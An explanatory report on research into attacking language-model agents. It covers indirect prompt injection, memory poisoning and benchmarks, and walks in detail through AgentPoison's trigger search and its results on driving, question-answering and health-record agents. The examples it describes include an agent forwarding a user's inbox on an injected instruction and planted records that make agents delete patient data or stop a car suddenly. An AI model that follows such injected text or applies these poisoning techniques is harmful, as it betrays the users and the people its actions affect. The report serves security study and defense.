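# Berkeley research on poisoning and hijacking the memory and retrieval of language-model agents

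## How language-model agents read, remember and act

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in steps. The model calls tools, such as an email client, a search engine or a code interpreter, and reads what they return. Many agents also have a memory, made up of records of earlier tasks or a collection of documents, which the software searches for material relevant to the current task. Both tools and memory expose the model to text written by strangers. Since 2024, security researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborators elsewhere have studied what an attacker can do with that text. They have planted false records in agents' memories, hidden instructions in material that agents read, and got coding agents to run dangerous programs. They have also built defenses, which other researchers have attacked.

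Much of this work comes from the group of Dawn Song, a computer science professor who co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI), according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page. Undated slides from the center name the finance scholar Christine Parlour as the other co-director and count 18 faculty members. Most of the papers also have authors from other institutions. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) published AgentPoison, an attack that makes an agent retrieve planted records. Song was the only Berkeley author; the first author was at the University of Chicago, Bo Li at Chicago and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Chaowei Xiao at Wisconsin–Madison. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to limit the tool calls an agent may make, has four authors at Berkeley, two at UC Santa Barbara (Wenbo Guo and Hongwei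 Li) and one at the National University of Singapore (Linyu Wu). Guo also worked with Song's group on AgentVigil, a program that searches automatically for effective injected instructions. David Wagner, who leads a separate security group at Berkeley, wrote *StruQ* (2024) with Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet and Chawin Sitawarin. It presents a method for training models to ignore instructions in data.

### The agent loop

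Shi and colleagues use an email example to explain how an agent works. A user asks an assistant to carry out the items in a message headed "TODOs for the week". The request does not list the items, so the agent has to find out what they are while it works.

1. It calls an email-search tool, with the sender and the subject line as arguments. The tool returns the message, which asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack.
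2. It calls a tool that looks up the account, and gets back the user's Slack name.
3. It calls an email-reading tool and gets back the twenty latest messages.
4. It writes the summary and calls a Slack tool, with the user's name as the recipient and the summary as the body. Then it reports that the task is done.

A tool call is a structured request containing the name of a function and its arguments. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it recognizes the request, runs the function and puts the result into the model's next input.

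An agent works in a loop, with the user's request as the first observation, o₀. At step i the agent A reads the latest observation and produces an action, cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁). If the action is a tool call, the environment E (the mailbox, the Slack workspace, the file system) executes it and returns a new observation, oᵢ = E(cᵢ), which may be an error message. The loop ends when the agent gives a final answer or uses up its allotted steps. Both the agent and the environment keep state between steps, so an email the agent reads at one step can still affect what it does several steps later.

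### Retrieval from memory

An agent with a memory also looks for past cases that resemble the present one. In the design that Chen and colleagues describe, the memory is a database of pairs (k, v), where the key k is an earlier request and the value v is its solution. An embedder, which is a model that turns text into a vector, maps every key to a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. When a new query q arrives, the same embedder maps it into the same space, and the software compares it with each key by cosine similarity:

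cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

Here q and k are the two vectors. The numerator multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The K pairs with the highest similarity go into the model's input as worked examples, and the model produces its next action from the query and those examples. (Chen and colleagues print "minimum" instead of "maximum" here, evidently by mistake.) Putting retrieved records into the input before the model answers or acts is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

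Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the query "summarize my new email" has the embedding (4, 3), a vector of length 5, and the memory holds three records.

| Stored request | Vector | q · k | Length of k | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize this week's messages | (3, 4) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 |
| List unread email | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
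| Book a table for two | (0, 2) | 6 | 2 | 0.60 |

With K = 2, the two highest-ranked records enter the model's input. Suppose someone adds a fourth record whose key is (8, 6). The dot product is 50 and the lengths are 5 and 10, so the cosine is 1. The new record ranks first, and "List unread email" drops out of the top two. The calculation doesn't use the value stored with a key, so a harmful plan with a well-placed key reaches the model as easily as a sound one.

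Agents write to their memories as well as read from them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, assume that an agent saves a history of each task to a database after carrying it out. The same agent, or another that shares the database, may later retrieve that history as an example to plan from.

### Why the model confuses data with instructions

When the model runs, the user's request, the retrieved records and the tool results are all part of one long text. Suppose a stranger sent one of the twenty emails in the example and wrote into it a request to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the agent then calls the email-sending tool with that address and the contents of the inbox as arguments, and posts the summary to Slack as planned. The user gets the summary and may notice nothing.

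In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces such failures to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It likens the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be prevented. With parameterised queries, a database engine never interprets a user's input as a command. A language model has nowhere to apply such a rule, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and no part of that text has special status. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can induce to misuse its privileges, and thinks it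 quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem.

Early measurements agree with this account. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports tests of nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Even with the instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing orders) and the data in the user's message, the models did not keep them apart. Prompt engineering, prompt optimization and fine-tuning also failed to produce a model that separated them reliably and remained useful. Those models are now several generations old, so the results don't indicate current failure rates. But Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *LLM agents security duality*, still attribute prompt injection to the same architectural cause, which is that agents flatten every source into a single context.

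Telling the email assistant to ignore all instructions in data would not solve the problem. The to-do list is an instruction that arrives in a tool result, and the user wants the agent to follow it. The stranger's request to forward the inbox also arrives in a tool result.

### Where an outsider can write

An attacker who cannot alter the model or the user's request can still attack the agent through its stored records, its tool results, and the code it has to run.

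Stored records are exposed to tampering when a company keeps its agent's memory with an outside retrieval service or fills a knowledge base from pages that anyone can edit. Chen and colleagues give Wikipedia as an example of such pages. Xu and colleagues add that agents often don't strictly track where a record came from and have no good way to revoke it, so text from one session can return in another as trusted context.

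Tool results include emails, web pages, shared documents and messages from other agents. Xu and colleagues point out that false evidence in these results can be enough for an attack, even without a command, because the agent plans its next steps based on what it has read.

A coding agent can run code through an interpreter and a command line. If it runs somebody else's program, that program has the agent's permissions. NIST notes that some applications execute commands built from a model's output without human supervision. Malicious text can therefore lead to deleted files or stolen passwords.

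### Jailbreaking, injection and poisoning

Writers on AI security use several names for malicious text, and the clearest way to tell them apart is by who writes the text and how long it lasts.

NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, for instance to obtain an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. The user writes the text, which ordinarily takes effect in the same conversation.

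In an indirect prompt injection, a third party puts text in a resource that the agent will read later, such as a web page or email. The user is often the victim. The text takes effect once the agent reads it, and usually stops affecting the agent when the task ends and the software clears the context. However, it remains in the web page or email for the next agent that opens it.

Memory poisoning is also usually the work of someone other than the victim, but here the text goes into the agent's own memory store. It stays there until somebody deletes it, and the agent may complete many harmless tasks before a query retrieves it. Unlike the older practice of poisoning training data, memory poisoning changes only the stored records and leaves the model's weights untouched.

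These categories of attack overlap. NIST classes the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, and notes that injections may use jailbreak techniques. Zhang and colleagues list memory poisoning separately, but in their set-up the attacker carries it out by injection. A planted instruction misleads the agent once, the agent saves the episode, and it later retrieves the bad plan as an example to imitate. Zhang and colleagues also define "direct prompt injection" more broadly. In NIST's definition the attacker is the system's primary user, while they also include someone who intercepts and alters another person's prompt.

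### AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench

Percentages for attacks and defenses mean little unless researchers use the same tasks and scoring. Two benchmarks provide common tasks and scoring, and Shi and colleagues test Progent on both.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, tests agents in simulated applications whose contents they can read and change with 74 tools. A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the appointments on a given day. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's Facebook security code to an outside address. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task from the same application. The software puts the attacker's text where untrusted content would naturally appear, such as an email body, and gives the agent the user's request.

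| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Short programs score each run by checking the final state of the applications, such as whether the email was sent or the money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge. They report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. One percentage point on the full set is about six pairs. If an attacker tries several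 texts on each pair, the pair counts as a success when any of them works.

An attack's wording considerably affects its success rate. Against GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, one generic message had an attack success rate (ASR) of 45.8%. Addressing the model and the user by their correct names raised it to 47.7%, while using the wrong name for the user lowered it to 23.2%. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that a fixed list of attacks is a poor test, because it is easy to build a defense that stops any particular text. They therefore designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at a given defense.

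Agent Security Bench (ASB), by Zhang and colleagues from Zhejiang University and Rutgers, tests ten agents in ten scenarios, from e-commerce to autonomous driving, with 50 legitimate tasks, 20 ordinary tools and 400 attack tools. It uses "target task" and "injected task" for what AgentDojo calls a user task and an injection task. The attacker can add tools to the agent's toolkit, for example through a third-party marketplace, and tries to make the agent use them. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attacked tasks in which the agent successfully uses the attacker's tools. A legitimate task counts as complete when the agent has used all the tools it requires. ASRs on ASB and AgentDojo are not comparable, because ASB scores which tools the agent used, while AgentDojo scores what happened in the simulated world.

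On Agent Security Bench, indirect prompt injection had an average success rate of 27.55% across 13 models from 2024, compared with 7.92% for memory poisoning. An attack that combined direct injection, indirect injection and memory poisoning reached 84.30%. The memory-poisoning attacker could not inspect the database or the embedder, so a better-informed attacker could succeed more often.

A low attack success rate (ASR) can also reflect a model's lack of ability. Both teams found that weak models were often hard to attack because they could not carry out the attacker's task any better than the user's. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR on ASB, 19.01%, and completed none of the legitimate tasks. To expose such cases, Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of tasks a model completes without an attack by (1 − ASR). Mixtral scores zero, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed every task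 and had an ASR of 56.44%, scores 43.56%.

The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies it to 13 models from six providers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 task pairs, though the total differs between papers. *StepGuard* (2026) adds a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks that require the agent to change its plan partway through. Some third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, like the to-do list in the email example, and a defense that discards every instruction it finds in data would discard those too.

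## How AgentPoison makes an agent retrieve planted records

A planted record has no effect until a query retrieves it. AgentPoison uses a trigger, a short string of text that the attacker inserts into the planted keys and that must also appear in the victim's query. A search program chooses the trigger's words so that any query containing them lands close to the planted keys and far from the rest of the memory. The attacker therefore doesn't have to predict the rest of the query, which they usually can't do when writing the record. Placing keys near many common queries would also get the record retrieved, but it would come up often, including for people the attacker isn't targeting, and somebody would soon notice the agent misbehaving.

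### What the attacker can do

*AGENTPOISON* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) assumes an attacker who can add a few records to the agent's memory. The attacker also has white-box access to the embedder, meaning a copy whose internal calculations the attacker can follow.

AgentPoison adds planted key–value pairs to an agent's clean memory. Each planted key is an ordinary query with a trigger inserted, and each value is a worked example that ends in the attacker's chosen action. Chen and colleagues added 20 records to the roughly 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, 4 to a question-answering agent's knowledge base of 10,000 passages, and 2 to the 700 in a health-records agent's memory. They report the planted share as less than 0.1% in every experiment, although 2 in 700 is nearly 0.3%.

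For the question-answering and health-records agents, Chen and colleagues made each planted record by taking a real example, inserting the trigger and replacing the correct action with the harmful one. Anyone who checks one of these records can see that its solution is wrong. For the driving agent, they searched the training data for situations in which stopping had been the right decision, and inserted the trigger without changing anything else. Each of these records is a correct example with an odd phrase in it, but together they are harmful because every one pairs the phrase with a stop.

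The search for a trigger requires more than this threat model lists. Its inputs include a sample of ordinary queries, the places where the existing keys cluster, and a language model to test triggers on. An attacker can get all of these for an agent built on a public dataset, but would have to estimate the clusters from similar data for a company's private memory. *MEMSAD* (2026), a study of defenses, compares the access that three memory attacks require. AgentPoison requires the most because the attacker must be able to write arbitrary text into the store, while the other two attacks work through ordinary interaction with the agent.

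### Who puts the trigger in the query

In the tests, the researchers themselves inserted the trigger into the queries. They don't explain in their threat model how it would get there in real use. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) objects that earlier work relies on strong assumptions, including that an attacker can put triggers into other users' queries.

*MemPoison* (2026), a later attack that also uses triggers, suggests several ways the trigger could reach the agent. The attacker can hide it in a web page, document or email that a user asks the agent to summarize. The attacker can also fit the phrase to the habits of particular users, who may then type it on their own. Or the attacker can send the triggered query themselves, which makes sense when several people share an agent and the harm falls on someone else. For example, a stranger's query could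 make a hospital's agent delete a patient's data.

Hiding the trigger in a web page's text works against the kind of agent AgentPoison targets only if the agent searches its memory with the text it is reading. If the software embeds only the user's typed request, the trigger never reaches the embedder. *MemVenom* (2026) describes an attack on web agents that search their memory with a screenshot of the current page. The trigger is a small image in a fixed part of the page, so the victim only has to visit the page.

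How an attacker can insert the trigger depends on how the agent builds its queries. The driving agent searches its memory with text written by software, not by a passenger. The text lists the car's speed and heading and the objects around it, and in a printed example the trigger follows that list. An attacker would therefore need control over a component that supplies the text. The documentation of the researchers' code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *AgentPoison* (2024), lists options for tampering with the perception tools, the vehicle's state and the mission goal. Each would be a separate break-in, in addition to the access to the memory.

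### The attacker's goals and the problem of retrieval

Let f(q) be the embedding of a query q, and let q ⊕ x be the same query with the trigger inserted, at any position. R(q) stands for the K records that the software retrieves for q from the poisoned memory, and M(q, R(q)) for the action that the language model then produces. The attacker wants both of these probabilities, taken over ordinary queries, to be high:

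Pr[ M(q ⊕ x, R(q ⊕ x)) = a* ]

Pr[ M(q, R(q)) = a(q) ]

Here a* is the malicious action, such as stopping suddenly or deleting a patient's data, and a(q) is the correct action for q. High values mean that the agent misbehaves when the trigger is present and works normally when it is absent. An attacker who only wanted to make the agent perform worse could ignore the second probability.

An arbitrary trigger usually fails at retrieval because it adds only a few meaningless words to a query, so the query's embedding stays near records about the same subject. The planted keys are also queries with the trigger added, so a key made from a query about a pedestrian stays near other records about pedestrians, and one made from a query about a parked truck stays near records about parked trucks. This leaves the planted records scattered among thousands of genuine ones, and a triggered query retrieves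 the genuine ones first.

Getting one planted record into the results may not be enough either, because the driving agent retrieves several experiences and then has a language model choose the most relevant one, which may well be genuine. Chen and colleagues therefore count retrieval as successful only when every retrieved record is planted.

### Four losses

It is hard to maximize the two probabilities directly, because the trigger affects both which records come back and what the model does with them. Chen and colleagues replace them with four losses, which are numbers that the search tries to make small or keep below a limit:

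minimize L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x)

subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh

The two losses in the upper line, L_uni and L_cpt, concern retrieval. λ sets the weight of L_cpt relative to L_uni, and the published list of settings doesn't include its value. The limits η_tar and η_coh concern the agent's action and the readability of the text, respectively. The program averages every loss over a sample Q of ordinary queries q₁, q₂ and so on.

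The uniqueness loss measures how far triggered queries lie from normal ones. A standard clustering method such as k-means divides the benign keys into N groups and returns the center of each, c₁ to c_N. Then

L_uni(x) = −(1 / (N·|Q|)) Σₙ Σⱼ ‖f(qⱼ ⊕ x) − cₙ‖

This loss is the negative of the average distance between a triggered query and a cluster center, so minimizing it increases that distance.

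Distance alone would let the triggered queries fly off in different directions, each far from the benign keys and far from the planted ones too. The compactness loss keeps them together:

L_cpt(x) = (1 / |Q|) Σⱼ ‖f(qⱼ ⊕ x) − m(x)‖

where m(x) is the average embedding of all the triggered queries in the sample. On its own, this loss could pull the triggered queries into a tight bunch in the middle of the benign records, which is why the search needs both.

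Neither formula has a separate term for the planted keys. None is needed, because each planted key is an ordinary query with the trigger inserted. The planted keys are therefore drawn into the same remote cluster as other triggered queries, and a new query containing the trigger should land there too.

The target-generation loss checks that the retrieved examples have the intended effect on the model:

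L_tar(x) = −(1 / |Q|) Σⱼ p(a* | qⱼ ⊕ x, R(qⱼ ⊕ x))

Here p is the probability that the language model produces the malicious action, given the triggered query and the retrieved records. The loss ranges from −1, when the model always produces the action, to 0, when it never does. Chen and colleagues set the upper limit, η_tar, at 0.8, which the loss can never exceed. The code's documentation on Ecosyste.ms describes the corresponding setting as a threshold for the attack success rate, so the researchers probably meant a success rate of at least 0.8, or a loss of at most −0.8.

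An attacker can calculate p only for a model that reveals its output probabilities. For a closed model the attacker runs the triggered queries and counts how often the malicious action appears. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate becomes accurate with a polynomial number of samples. For an error of ε with probability at least 1 − γ, their sufficient number is

N ≥ (64 / ε²) · (2d · ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ))

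where d reflects the complexity of the functions the attacker is estimating. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and the smallest possible d, which is 1, the formula gives about 89,000 samples. The theorem shows that sampling works in principle, and an attacker with a limited budget would have to accept much rougher estimates.

The coherence loss measures how natural the triggered query looks to a small language model, for which Chen and colleagues used GPT-2:

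L_coh(x) = −(1 / T) Σᵢ log p_b(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The wᵢ are the T tokens of the query with its trigger, and p_b is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each token given the preceding ones. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the loss would be 2.3, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6. Some defenses reject inputs to which a language model assigns low probability, and a trigger with a low coherence loss is more likely to get past them. The loss covers the whole query, so the trigger has to fit the surrounding text wherever the attacker inserts it.

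The retrieval losses use straight-line distance, while the agent ranks records by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. A trigger that made every embedding longer without changing its direction would lower the uniqueness loss but leave the ranking unchanged. This mismatch disappears for vectors of length 1, because the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2cos, so a larger distance always means a smaller cosine.

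Related experiments support the general approach of optimizing a text's position in embedding space to get it retrieved. *TROPT* (2026) compares 14 methods for optimizing text, each of which adds 30 tokens to a malicious passage to bring its embedding closer to the average embedding of a set of queries. Methods that achieved a better loss also tended to get their passages into the top ten results more often, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on the queries used in the optimization and 0.95 on new ones. But *TROPT* uses cosine similarity in its loss, so the result doesn't show whether AgentPoison's distances are the best choice.

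### A worked example in two dimensions

The coordinates in this example are invented. A driving agent's memory holds three genuine records and two planted by the attacker, and the agent retrieves the two records with the highest cosine similarity to the query. All vectors have length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

Without a trigger, the victim's query has the embedding (0.96, 0.28). An arbitrary trigger moves it a little, to (0.8, 0.6), and the trigger that the search finds moves it to (0.28, −0.96). The planted keys also move because they contain the trigger, while the genuine keys stay where they are.

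| Record | Key with arbitrary trigger | Cosine with triggered query | Key with optimized trigger | Cosine with triggered query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | (1, 0) | 0.80 | (1, 0) | 0.28 |
| Bicycle ahead | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 |
| Pedestrian crossing | (0, 1) | 0.60 | (0, 1) | −0.96 |
| Planted record A | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.60 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.94 |
| Planted record B | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.35 | (0, −1) | 0.96 |

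With the arbitrary trigger, the agent retrieves "Bicycle ahead" and "Clear road", so the attack fails. The agent also retrieves a planted record for a user who never used the trigger. Without the trigger, the query has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "Clear road", 0.84 with planted record A and 0.80 with "Bicycle ahead", so the agent retrieves "Clear road" and record A.

The query with the optimized trigger retrieves only the two planted records. Without the trigger, the query now has cosine similarities of 0.35 and −0.28 with those records, so it again retrieves "Clear road" and "Bicycle ahead".

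The change lowers both losses. If the three genuine keys are the cluster centers and the sample Q consists of the triggered query and the two planted keys, the average distance from the centers rises from 0.85 to 1.63, so the uniqueness loss falls from −0.85 to −1.63. The compactness loss falls from 0.71 to 0.23.

### How the search finds a trigger

The search improves a trigger by replacing one token at a time. Tokens are discrete, so the program can't adjust them gradually as it would a number, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

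1. The attacker asks a language model for a string of a fixed length that suits the agent's task and shouldn't change its answer. Chen and colleagues used six tokens for the driving agent, five for the question-answering agent and two for the health-records agent, mainly according to the length of the usual queries.
2. The program picks one position in the trigger at random and uses the embedder's gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would most reduce L_uni + λ · L_cpt. It keeps the best 500.
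3. From these it draws 100 at random, favoring tokens that give the query a low coherence loss.
4. It tests the remaining tokens on the language model. A token survives if its target-generation loss meets the limit η_tar, or is at least no worse than in the previous round.
5. Among the survivors it chooses the replacement with the lowest L_uni + λ · L_cpt, provided that this is no higher than before. Then it returns to step 2.

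The gradient in step 2 saves most of the work. Inside the embedder each token t has a vector eₜ, and the gradient g shows how the retrieval loss changes as that vector changes. Replacing t with another token u changes the loss by approximately

(eᵤ − eₜ) · g

The term eₜ · g is the same for every candidate, so the program can rank the whole vocabulary by eᵤ · g alone, without running the embedder again for each token. The technique comes from HotFlip, a 2017 method for attacking text classifiers. It is an approximation, since it treats the loss as linear and two tokens may lie far apart, so the program uses it to shortlist candidates and calculates their real losses before accepting one. The attacker wants white-box access to an embedder in order to compute the gradient. *MemPoison* relies on the same kind of access, but to a local substitute for the victim's embedder.

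The filters are looser than the constraints in the formal problem. Chen and colleagues found that a suitable value for η_coh depends heavily on the data, so they use the random draw in step 3 instead of a fixed limit. They also relaxed the limit on the target-generation loss because hardly any candidates meet it in the first rounds of the search. The relaxed rule lets the search keep a weak trigger as long as it isn't getting weaker.

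The printed algorithm has the sign wrong in two places. It is more likely to draw tokens with higher coherence loss, which are the more awkward ones, and it keeps the candidates with the highest retrieval loss. The accompanying text makes clear that both steps should favor lower loss.

Chen and colleagues call the procedure a beam search, which can carry several triggers forward and keeps the best b after each round. In their published settings b is 1, so the program followed a single trigger and took the best available replacement each time. Such a search can stop at a trigger that no single replacement improves, even if a better trigger exists. Choosing the position at random gives the search new options in each round. In plots of the embeddings, triggered queries start out scattered and form a separate cluster by round 15.

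When the search ends, the attacker inserts the trigger into a few ordinary queries, attaches the prepared solutions, and adds the resulting records to the memory.

### Why the attack needs no model training

AgentPoison changes only the stored records, so the attacker doesn't have to access the training process or persuade the victim to use a tampered model. It calculates gradients, as training does, but uses them to choose the words of the trigger.

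The harmful behavior comes from in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. When all the retrieved cases contain the same unusual phrase and end in the same action, the model tends to repeat that action for a new query containing the phrase. Chen and colleagues think isolating the triggered queries also helps here, because a phrase with a distinct meaning is easier to associate with an action, but they offer this as an intuition and don't test it separately.

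Retraining or replacing the agent's language model does not remove the planted records, so the next model will read them too.

### How the method differs from earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues compared AgentPoison with four existing methods, some of which they had to adapt because those methods were not designed for agents with memory.

| Method | Original use | How it chose the trigger in the comparison |
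|---|---|---|
| GCG | Jailbreaking | Gradient search on the target-generation loss |
| AutoDAN | Jailbreaking with readable text | Target-generation loss combined with the chance of retrieving a planted record |
| Corpus poisoning (CPA) | Getting passages retrieved for many queries | CPA's own retrieval objective |
| BadChain | Backdoors in worked examples within a prompt | A phrase written by a language model |
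| AgentPoison | Poisoning an agent's memory | Uniqueness and compactness, with limits on the other two losses |

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches for tokens that make a model produce a chosen output. In this comparison, its objective had no term for retrieval. BadChain also targets the model's output and assumes that the malicious examples are already in the prompt, whereas an agent with a memory has to retrieve them first. Poor retrieval by either method shows that an attacker has to optimize for retrieval, but it is little evidence of whether AgentPoison does so in the best way.

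AutoDAN is a closer rival because Chen and colleagues added retrieval to its objective after finding that AutoDAN performed badly without it. It uses a language model to write triggers that read well but tend to spell out the harmful action. The one for the health-records agent was an order to delete everything. Such a trigger looks suspicious to a person even if a language model rates it as fluent. GCG's triggers are strings of unrelated fragments. AgentPoison's triggers fall somewhere in between. The one for the driving agent resembles safety advice with a grammatical mistake, while the one for the health-records agent is two unconnected words.

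Corpus poisoning and AgentPoison both work on the embedding space, but corpus poisoning moves the planted text towards ordinary queries, while AgentPoison uses a trigger to move queries towards the planted records. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (2026) traces corpus poisoning to work by Zhong and colleagues in 2023 and describes it as the injection of passages that rank highly for many queries. Because queries vary so much, a few passages can't be close to all of them, and the attacker needs many more. Those that do rank highly also displace genuine records for everyone, which makes the agent's ordinary answers worse. AgentPoison needs only a few records because its trigger moves queries to a region where ordinary queries don't go, and in the experiments the agents' normal accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average. However, AgentPoison affects only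 queries into which somebody has managed to put the trigger, while corpus poisoning in its original form can affect anyone who asks an ordinary question.

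## What AgentPoison achieved on three agents

Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison on three agents that other researchers had built. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements and has a memory of about 23,000 driving experiences. The second agent uses ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. This agent searches 10,000 Wikipedia passages to answer questions from StrategyQA, a dataset that requires several steps of common-sense reasoning. EHRAgent writes code to handle requests about electronic health records. It normally starts with four stored experiences and adds more as it works. Almost every attack succeeded against a memory that small, so Chen and colleagues enlarged it with 700 experiences from successful runs.

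| Agent | Test cases | Planted records | Share of the store | Target action | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 250 | 20 | 0.09% | Sudden stop | The planned path strays too far from the correct one over three seconds |
| ReAct on StrategyQA | 229 | 4 | 0.04% | A remark about the trigger in the agent's reasoning | A wrong or unhelpful answer |
| EHRAgent | 100 | 2 | 0.29% | A stated decision to delete a patient's data | A deletion command in the code |

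Even one planted record would be 0.14% of EHRAgent's memory, which is above the published rate of less than 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues tested each agent with GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT in 2022, and with Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. The Llama 3 version of Agent-Driver used a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, while the other two agents used the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers also tested each agent with each of two embedders, one trained on pairs of matching and non-matching texts ("contrastive" training) and one trained together with the model that reads the retrieved text ("end-to-end" training). For the question-answering and health-records agents, they used the existing embedders DPR and REALM. For Agent-Driver, whose queries consist largely of numbers, they trained both embedders on driving data.

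### Four measures

- Retrieval success is the share of test cases in which every record the agent retrieves is a planted one.
- Action success is the share of those successful retrievals after which the agent produces the target action.
- End-to-end success is the share of all test cases in which the final effect occurs.
- Benign accuracy is the share of test cases without the trigger in which the agent, with the planted records in its memory, still acts correctly.

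The table below gives the results for all twelve combinations in percent. The last column gives benign accuracy with a clean memory, then with a poisoned one.

| Agent | Model | Embedder | Retrieval | Action | End-to-end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | GPT-3.5 | Contrastive | 80.0 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 91.6 → 91.1 |
| Agent-Driver | GPT-3.5 | End-to-end | 84.4 | 64.9 | 59.6 | 92.7 → 92.0 |
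| Agent-Driver | Llama 3 | Contrastive | 78.0 | 94.7 | 54.7 | 83.6 → 84.0 |
| Agent-Driver | Llama 3 | End-to-end | 82.4 | 93.2 | 58.9 | 83.0 → 82.4 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-3.5 | Contrastive | 65.5 | 73.6 | 58.6 | 66.7 → 65.7 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-3.5 | End-to-end | 64.7 | 54.7 | 70.7 | 59.6 → 57.6 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 | Contrastive | 58.4 | 22.5 | 72.3 | 47.5 → 47.5 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 | End-to-end | 66.7 | 21.7 | 72.5 | 51.0 → 47.0 |
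| EHRAgent | GPT-3.5 | Contrastive | 98.9 | 97.9 | 58.3 | 73.0 → 72.9 |
| EHRAgent | GPT-3.5 | End-to-end | 97.9 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 71.6 → 74.8 |
| EHRAgent | Llama 3 | Contrastive | 100.0 | 21.5 | 65.6 | 37.7 → 41.0 |
| EHRAgent | Llama 3 | End-to-end | 96.7 | 7.7 | 68.9 | 32.8 → 34.4 |

Chen and colleagues report average success rates across the three agents of 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for action and 62.6% end to end, with an average accuracy loss of 0.74 percentage points. In the abstract, they claim an average attack success rate of at least 80% "on each agent". Only the retrieval average reaches 80%, and retrieval falls short of that on StrategyQA. Retrieval success averages 81.2% for Agent-Driver, 98.4% for EHRAgent and 63.8% for StrategyQA, while end-to-end success averages 57.5%, 61.6% and 68.5%. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) quotes the retrieval and end-to-end averages separately,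 which is clearer.

The average accuracy loss of 0.74 points counts every gain as zero. With the gains included, the average loss is 0.03 points. There is no obvious reason planted records would make an agent more accurate, so EHRAgent's gains of up to 3.3 points are probably chance, and losses of similar size could be too. The largest loss was 4 points, on StrategyQA with Llama 3.

### What counts as end-to-end success

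The first three measures are not strictly successive stages, since an attack could fail on an earlier one and still succeed on a later one. On EHRAgent with Llama 3 and the end-to-end embedder, the agent stated the target decision after only 7.7% of successful retrievals, yet the deletion command appeared in 68.9% of all cases. Llama 3 presumably often copied the command from the planted examples without first stating the decision in the expected words.

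On StrategyQA, some of the counted attack successes may be ordinary mistakes by the agent. With Llama 3 and the end-to-end embedder, the rival attack BadChain filled the results with planted records in 1.2% of cases and never produced the target action, yet its end-to-end success rate was 45.1%. The same agent with a clean memory answered 49% of the questions incorrectly. Chen and colleagues report no end-to-end rate for unattacked agents, so readers cannot subtract the failures that would have happened anyway.

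A success rate also doesn't measure how much damage an attack does. On Agent-Driver, a path just over the permitted deviation counts the same as one that ends in a crash. In *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) used false edits to agents' memories to measure how far success and damage can diverge. Choosing the edits most likely to succeed raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points over a random choice, but added only 0.013 to the average loss on later tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the most harmful edits added 0.100.

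### Comparison with other attacks

Averaging the published results over the twelve combinations gives the following figures, with gains in accuracy again counted as zero.

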